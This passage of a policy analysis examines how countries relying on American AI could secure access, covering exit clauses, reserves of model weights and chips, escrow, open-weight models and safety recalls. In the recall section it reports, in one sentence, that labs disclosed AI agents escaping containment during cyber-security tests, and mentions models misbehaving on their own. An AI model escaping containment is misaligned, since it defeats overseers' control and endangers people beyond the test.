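This would help a partner in two ways. An international body, rather than the supplier alone, would judge the partner's conduct, and the partner would receive chips, which keep working after a quarrel. But a certificate would make a country eligible to buy without obliging anyone to sell, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige America to fuel Tarapur. The agreement would need a separate promise that certified countries could buy a stated share of production, and even then they would not get the best models.

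### Sharing benefits and sharing power

All these proposals are forms of benefit-sharing, in which the partner gets models, chips or money while the lab and its government decide what to build and who may use it. Under power-sharing, the partner also gets a say in those decisions, which is partly why Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey favour joint development.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* makes a related distinction between America's allies, which help to build the technology, and its clients, which buy it on conditions. Chavez expects countries that help with production to be safer, because keeping the supply chain running becomes a shared problem. That seems right for a country such as Japan, but helping to make chips doesn't give a country a say over the models that run on them.

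Partners could ask for a vote on training and release, or only on withdrawing access from a member. America is more likely to concede a vote on withdrawal, which also matters more for supply. Suppose a withdrawal needed American support and the votes of at least three of the five other members. If each of the five had a 20% chance of backing an unjustified American request, and they decided independently, the request would pass about 6% of the time. In practice the protection would be weaker, because Washington could put pressure on all five at once. Still, India's exemption from nuclear export rules has been safer because America cannot withdraw it without the other suppliers' agreement.

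A vote must also affect whether the members can use the model. If the weights and the operators are in the United States, the president can order the lab to cut off access regardless of how the members vote. The members would then have proof of a breach but no model. Their vote is only another promise unless they control something the lab needs to keep operating or hold a copy of the weights.

Power-sharing would slow decisions, which could be dangerous if a model began helping attackers. One compromise would let the United States suspend access on its own for fourteen days but require a vote of the members to extend the suspension. Under that rule, the eighteen-day ban of June 2026 would have needed the members' consent for its last four days, and the government would have had to show them its evidence.

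Belfield has also proposed an American-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together. This would strengthen members' position much more than a vote over someone else's product, since their own engineers would know how the models worked. The United States would have little reason to agree unless the allies offered something it could not easily get elsewhere, and the allies would have to settle the terms before handing it over.

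### Exit clauses

Long agreements need an exit clause, but one that is too easy to use can undermine the commitment. If either side can leave a ten-year agreement on a year's notice, the partner is only ever assured of one more year of access. America's 2007 nuclear agreement with India lets either side leave on a year's notice.

How much notice helps depends on how long the partner needs to replace what it loses. In the worked model, the captive partner loses 5.5 a year after a cutoff. If it needed two years to find another source, it would lose 11 without notice and 5.5 with a year's notice, provided it could start looking at once. Its promise not to buy from rivals should therefore end when the supplier gives notice, not when the service stops.

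What happens next should depend on why the agreement is ending. One reasonable set of terms would be:

| Reason | Access to models | Data centre and chips | The partner's promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner lets chips or models leak | Stops at once for the users involved; stops for everyone if a joint inquiry finds the state responsible | The operator may remove its chips | Security duties continue |
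| The lab wants to leave | Continues for two years | The host may buy the chips at a fixed price | Exclusivity ends when notice is given |
| The supplier's government orders a cutoff | Stops, but customers get their data back | The host may buy the chips under a licence granted in advance | Exclusivity ends at once |
| A model proves dangerous | That model stops for everyone; older ones continue | No change | Exclusivity ends if the stoppage exceeds 30 days |

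The licence granted in advance is the weakest part, because the government that orders the cutoff could also revoke the licence. It would be more dependable for the host to own some of the chips from the start. The security duties should continue in every case, as nuclear safeguards do under the 2007 agreement. A supplier will offer more generous exit terms if it knows its technology won't go straight to a rival.

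### The supplier's objections

American officials worry most about leakage. A Chinese company doesn't have to smuggle a chip if it can rent one in Malaysia over the internet. The November 2026 rule now requires data centres to check who owns their customers. Johnson mentions reports that some of the chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may have gone to China. Hosting frontier models in more places also creates more chances to steal their weights.

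Monitoring can address part of this problem. G42 is testing a system that would give American partners a real-time view of how the Emirates use American chips, with cryptographic records of each piece of work. This description comes from the Emirati embassy, so the system may be less thorough than it sounds. If it works, it could also protect the host country, which could produce the records if Washington accused it of diverting chips, as long as it had kept its own copy. The system would do less against distillation, because the customer's requests may look like ordinary use.

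Washington also wants to keep its freedom of action. GPPi expects any American administration to use access as both an incentive and a threat while the United States is ahead, and publishing the grounds for withdrawal would weaken the threat. The government might also face a danger it had not listed. A short emergency power deals with most of that risk, but it does not satisfy the wish to use AI access as leverage in disputes over tariffs or defence spending, and partners want a commitment precisely to prevent such leverage.

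Keeping that freedom gives customers a reason to seek alternatives. Chavez counted roughly 40 government-backed national AI projects in about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. He attributes much of this growth to unease about American policy, though governments also want models in their own languages and jobs for their own engineers. Each project that succeeds gives a customer another source of AI.

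The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) urges the United States to become the world's default AI supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. That gives the United States a reason to offer good terms now, while customers can still choose. The reason will be weaker once those customers have built their hospitals, banks and ministries around American models. A partner that wants published grounds for withdrawing access, chips in its own name or a vote should get them before agreeing to exclusivity, because it is unlikely to get them afterwards.

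## Keeping model weights and computing power in reserve

A partner that fears a broken access promise could try to build the AI equivalent of a fuel bank by storing model weights and the chips that run them. Leicht's warning that nobody can stockpile AI capability holds for a hosted service, but not for the weights and chips that produce it.

### What a reserve would contain

Model weights take up little storage space. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on a single disk.

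Running the model costs far more than storing it, because the chips have to hold all of its weights in memory. Advanced AI chips have roughly 200 to 300 gigabytes each, so one working copy needs ten to fifteen chips, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. If each pair of servers can serve 200 people at once, a country that wants capacity for 50,000 users in the busiest hour needs 250 pairs, or 4,000 chips, which would draw about 8 megawatts. Automated agents that work all day would need many times more.

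The reserve also needs the software that spreads a model across many chips, the tools that let the model act as an agent, and the classifiers that screen requests. Labs tune this software to particular hardware. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, so a country with Nvidia chips would have to check that it had the version written for them. As with ordinary software escrow, the only good check is to build the system and run it.

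Engineers have to know how to put the reserve into service quickly, and the cheapest way to keep them in practice is to use it every day for a ministry's routine work. Belfield's plan for an American-led partnership, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), includes a similar option. The partnership would send the weights of its jointly trained model to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, and that organization could adapt the model and offer it to local users.

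Keeping the reserve at a single site would be risky. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) reports that Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that Emirati rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of backups abroad. Two allies that held copies of the weights for each other would be safer than one country relying on a single fortified site.

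### A reserve that loses half its value each year

In the worked model, a reserve that raises the partner's fallback from 2 to 4 also raises its yearly return from 5.5 to 6.5, even if the partner never uses the reserve. But newer AI models would soon make the stored one less useful. Suppose that, without updates, the 2 that the reserve adds to the fallback halves each year.

| Age of the stored model | Partner's fallback | Partner's yearly return |
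|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 6.5 |
| One year | 3 | 6.0 |
| Two years | 2.5 | 5.75 |

To get back to the 7.5 it had before the surrender, the partner needs a fallback of 6, which even a new model does not provide. The reserve would therefore have to be worth as much as everything the partner gave up.

At δ = 0.9, the better terms from a single deposit are worth about 1.8 to the partner today. They would be worth 10 if the lab kept the reserve up to date forever. Most of the value is in the updates, which the supplier provides and would stop as soon as it cut the partner off, so a promise to update a reserve is itself a promise of continued access.

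The reserve helps even less against a permanent cutoff, which costs the partner 55 in today's money. If the reserve is new on the day of the cutoff and decays afterwards, it reduces the loss to about 51. Four-fifths of that reduction comes in the first two years. The reserve gives the partner time to find another supplier, much as gas storage did for Germany.

Halving is a guess, and how fast a stored model loses value depends on the job. ORF Middle East argues that open Chinese models are already good enough for most business work, and a model that summarises case files well today will still do so in two years. In cyber defence, a stored model might lose most of its value within months because the attackers will have newer models.

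A lab has no commercial reason to offer a reserve for free, since it loses whatever the partner gains in bargaining. Offering the reserve makes more sense as part of the compensation for the partner giving up its leverage. If the reserve stayed current, the partner would lose 1 a year instead of 2 by giving up that leverage, so it would need half as much compensation up front.

### Three ways to hold it

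| | Weights with a neutral custodian | Encrypted weights on the partner's soil | Computing capacity without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block release | The custodian or its government; Washington, by forbidding deposits or release | Whoever holds the key; the chip maker, if it must approve the machines | The cloud operator, if the partner rents; nobody quickly, if it owns the chips |
| What law governs it | The custodian's country's, plus American export rules | The partner's for the building, American export rules for the key | Contract or property law where the chips are, plus their export licence |
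| What theft would cost | The lab's most valuable asset | The same, if the thief also gets past the encryption | Some chips, but no model |

A neutral custodian would work much like an agent in software escrow. It would test a copy of each new model. If access stopped and the release condition was met, it would send the weights to the partner's data centre. It could instead run the model for the partner, which would keep the weights in one place but require the custodian to own thousands of chips.

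American law could apply to the weights even after a custodian receives them. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the Diffusion Rule covered even advanced models that foreigners had trained on American-controlled hardware, unless they published the weights. That rule is no longer in force, but Washington could revive the idea and order the custodian not to release anything. A custodian that depended on American banks or chips would find it hard to refuse. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan had an easier task because a buyer can replace American uranium with uranium from another supplier.

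Theft of model weights would also do far more damage than theft of reactor fuel. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could wipe out years of technological advantage, remove the model's safeguards and distribute it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights to a few sites, and cautions that securing them against the most capable states could take many years. If each site had a 2% chance of a theft in any year, a lab might tolerate one more site. Separate deposits in 25 countries would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft to about 40%, so it would be much safer for one custodian to serve many partners.

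The lab could instead put encrypted weights in the partner's own data centre and give the key to a third party. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar technique called model locking, in which chips encrypt a model during training. Approved chips can then run the model elsewhere only after an oversight body grants the key. Model locking is meant to prevent unapproved deployment, whereas the key holder for an access promise would have to release the key when the supplier stops the service.

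The partner would never see the weights, because the chips would decrypt them internally and would not run altered software. CNAS recommends a related technology, confidential computing, to keep a foreign customer's data hidden from the American cloud company. Here it would hide the American company's weights from the customer, which is harder because the customer has the machines in its own building and can spend years trying to break into them. Researchers have defeated comparable protections on ordinary server processors by attaching cheap equipment to the memory.

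If only the lab holds the key, the partner can't use its encrypted copy of the model without the lab's help. Five holders in different countries could instead each keep a piece of the key, with any three pieces enough to unlock the model. The US government would then have to persuade three holders to block a release, and a thief would have to steal three pieces. American export rules could still be a problem, because handing over the key can require the same permission as handing over the software, even though sending properly encrypted software abroad generally doesn't count as an export.

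A partner can reserve computing capacity without holding any model weights. It owns chips, or contracts for a fixed share of someone else's, and normally uses them for work that can wait. In a shortage, it uses them for hospitals and ministries instead. This protects well against pinching, because the partner can offer its own chips to a lab that blames a lack of capacity. In a cutoff, the chips' usefulness depends on which models the partner can find to run on them.

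Owning the chips matters here too. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends American-run cloud services for exports to countries that are not close allies, partly because the operator can revoke access. It notes that selling the chips outright gives up that control. That gives a partner a reason to buy chips. It can start without any lab's agreement, and the chips will run whatever weights it later obtains, so they are probably the right reserve to build first.

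### Chips as a hostage

Patell and Guest also propose escrow, but to back an American promise of restraint towards adversaries. The United States would leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if it broke the promise. The deposit would only have to be something the United States would be hurt by losing, so it need not be useful to the adversary, whereas a partner in an access deal wants something it can use.

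The first of three difficulties they see is deciding when to return the deposit. They suggest either leaving the chips abroad indefinitely or returning the deposit a fixed time after the United States reaches some threshold in AI development. The delay would give other countries time to negotiate or catch up. In an access deal, the equivalent would be to hold the deposit until the partner had a second supplier.

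Choosing the size of the deposit is just as awkward, because a large one would be politically impossible and a small one would not deter anybody. AI might also make America too rich to care about losing money, so one speculative suggestion is to deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive United States might also take the deposit back by force. The holder could make that harder by destroying the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack, so that the United States would have to strike its adversary and the holder at the same time.

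Destroying the chips would punish a supplier that broke an access promise, but it would leave the partner with nothing to run. The partner would rather seize them in working order. In the worked model, chips that the partner could seize and use would raise both the hostage H and the partner's fallback. But as Williamson pointed out, a holder who can use the hostage is tempted to claim a breach, so an outside arbitrator would have to decide when the partner could keep the chips.

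Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like their scheme today. A commercial version would require a much smaller concession, since American companies already keep chips in other countries.

### Weights that anyone can download

Open-weight models are a reserve that needs no custodian. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each one's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

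Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day, because published weights don't improve. Any reserve of model weights falls behind in the same way until it is updated with a newer release.

The lag is longer in cyber security. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap may have changed since.

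If the value of a stored model halves each year, a model 93 days behind is worth about 84% as much as a new one. On the same chips, Kimi K3.1 Pro would raise the partner's return to about 6.3 and Ergo to 6.2, compared with 6.5 for brand-new weights from an escrow. So an escrow currently adds little to what a partner can download for free. This comparison uses benchmark scores to measure usefulness, so it overstates the value of open models if their developers have tuned them to the tests. It also assumes that the partner's promise to the supplier allows the partner to keep open models, and the partner should make sure that it does.

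No government can withdraw a copy that the partner already holds. Even the industry letter defending open models, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Future releases are much less certain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises planners to assume that a policy could change the availability of any open model, and to keep lawfully obtained weights together with the capacity to run them.

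China has already drafted such a policy. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export it bans or restricts. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, takes the details from a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The rules would cover large models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 has enough parameters to be covered. The rules would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

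A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that installing a restricted model on local machines abroad would count as exporting the technology, but selling access to it over the internet would not (Yicai, *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口*, 2026). Of the two, the controls would thus cover only the form of supply that China can't take back. Officials in Washington also like hosted access because it can be revoked.

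So far the draft hasn't stopped the releases. According to the account Stan cites, DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and obtained the right to release models openly, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro almost three weeks after the draft appeared. Beijing also has reasons to allow the releases. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that they help offset China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to design for. But Cheung and Wang expect a system in which basic models circulate freely, frontier models face a security review, and the most sensitive stay in China. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* points out that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights.

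American open-weight models are a partial substitute, but they carry political risks of their own. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes a joint letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft and more than twenty other companies rejected a ban on open weights, which suggests that someone was considering one. ORF Middle East expects the United States to more closely scrutinize foreign companies that build on Chinese models, as it did with Huawei's telecom equipment.

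An open-weight model may also have a back door that its users can't find, because the training data stays secret. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. These risks are a reason to keep models from several developers in reserve, which costs little when each fits on a disk, and to test them before they are needed.

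An escrow of closed weights would become valuable if open releases stopped. A contract could therefore require the lab to deposit a model only when the best open one falls more than, say, nine months behind. The lab would give up almost nothing today, and the partner would have protection against the event that would hurt it most. The parties would have to appoint the custodian and obtain the permissions at the start, since Washington would be less willing to grant permission once open models had disappeared.

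### The case for keeping a recall

Any reserve that works without the supplier's consent creates a safety problem, because the lab cannot patch or withdraw a copy it does not control. It can withdraw a hosted model or patch it within hours. Labs often learn what a model can do only after releasing it. Someone may find a way past the model's safeguards, or it may prove better than expected at helping an attacker, or it may misbehave on its own. CNAS notes that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cyber-security tests.

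A partner would also be using the reserve just after losing its supplier, and possibly while under attack. The engineers who understood the model best would be forbidden to help. If a serious flaw were discovered, the partner would have a strong incentive to keep running the model and hope the flaw caused no harm.

The best argument against an unconditional reserve is that it could endanger many people who had no part in the deal. If the reserve helped someone build a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere, so the partner's willingness to accept the risk isn't enough, and no compensation clause would solve the problem.

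If the supplier could recall the reserve for any reason, the reserve would give customers no protection against the supplier. The American government presented the June 2026 ban as a response to a safety flaw. If the same officials could have recalled a reserve for the same reason, customers would have lost both the service and the reserve that evening. A supplier that wanted to pressure a partner could always find a flaw to cite, because every model has flaws.

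Whether a recall reduces the danger also depends on what other available models can do. When Anthropic tested the flaw that had alarmed the government, it found that eight other models could do the same thing, including one that anyone could download. Recalling a partner's reserve in such a case would protect nobody. A supplier's case for a recall is strongest when its model can do harm that no open model can, and at present that mostly applies to its newest model.

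### Rules for a limited recall

One simple rule is to deposit only older models. A six-month delay would give users and testers time to find the worst flaws before the weights left the lab. In the worked model, the partner would lose about 0.3 a year from the delay. At the moment, though, the partner could download a better model than the deposited one for free, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three months behind. The delay makes most sense for cyber capabilities, where open models are further behind, or if open releases end.

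A fixed delay is also a crude measure of a model's danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends deciding how openly to release a model from a rigorous risk assessment and evidence of its safety. An escrow could likewise admit a model only after it passes agreed tests, however long that takes. The lab should not be the only tester, or it could keep the reserve empty by never finishing the tests.

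Independent review could help distinguish a recall from a cutoff. The lab would show its evidence to a small panel of technical experts chosen by both sides before any dispute. The panel would ask whether the flaw was real, whether the model made serious harm easier than existing open models did, and whether a patch would be enough. It would also ask whether the lab was withdrawing the model from its customers at home, since a supplier that believed a model was too dangerous would not keep selling it to Americans. The June 2026 withdrawal would have passed this last test, but only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones.

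A model may be too dangerous to leave running while a panel decides whether to confirm its recall. The lab could be allowed to suspend the model immediately for thirty days, after which the reserve would reopen unless the panel had confirmed the recall. The partner would lose only about 0.16 from a month's suspension, since the reserve adds 2 a year. The contract would have to cap the total days of suspension per year, or the lab could keep the reserve closed by reporting a new flaw each time the thirty days were about to end.

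A suspension is harder to enforce than to draft. If the chips stop unless the key holders renew permission every week, the holders can recall a model by not renewing, but they can also cut off the partner that way. If the chips run until they receive an order to stop, the partner can block the order by unplugging the network cable. Weekly renewal by any three of five key holders seems the better compromise, provided that the holders must renew unless the panel tells them not to or a valid thirty-day suspension is in force. Once a custodian has handed over unencrypted weights, the only way to recall them is to ask for them back.

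Whatever the procedure, a recall should remove only one model and leave its predecessors in the reserve. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could still use Opus 4.8. If the previous model were a year old, the partner's return would fall from 6.5 to 6.0, a tolerable loss for removing a dangerous model. Keeping several generations adds little to storage costs. It also makes an honest recall easier for the partner to accept and reduces what the supplier would gain from a dishonest one.

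These rules would suit a model that drafts documents, writes software or helps doctors, but they fit restricted models such as Mythos 5 poorly. The ability that makes such a model useful for defending a country's networks also makes a copy dangerous if it is stolen or can't be recalled. A lab would therefore have good reason to keep such a model out of any reserve, even though it is the one a partner would miss most during a cyberattack.
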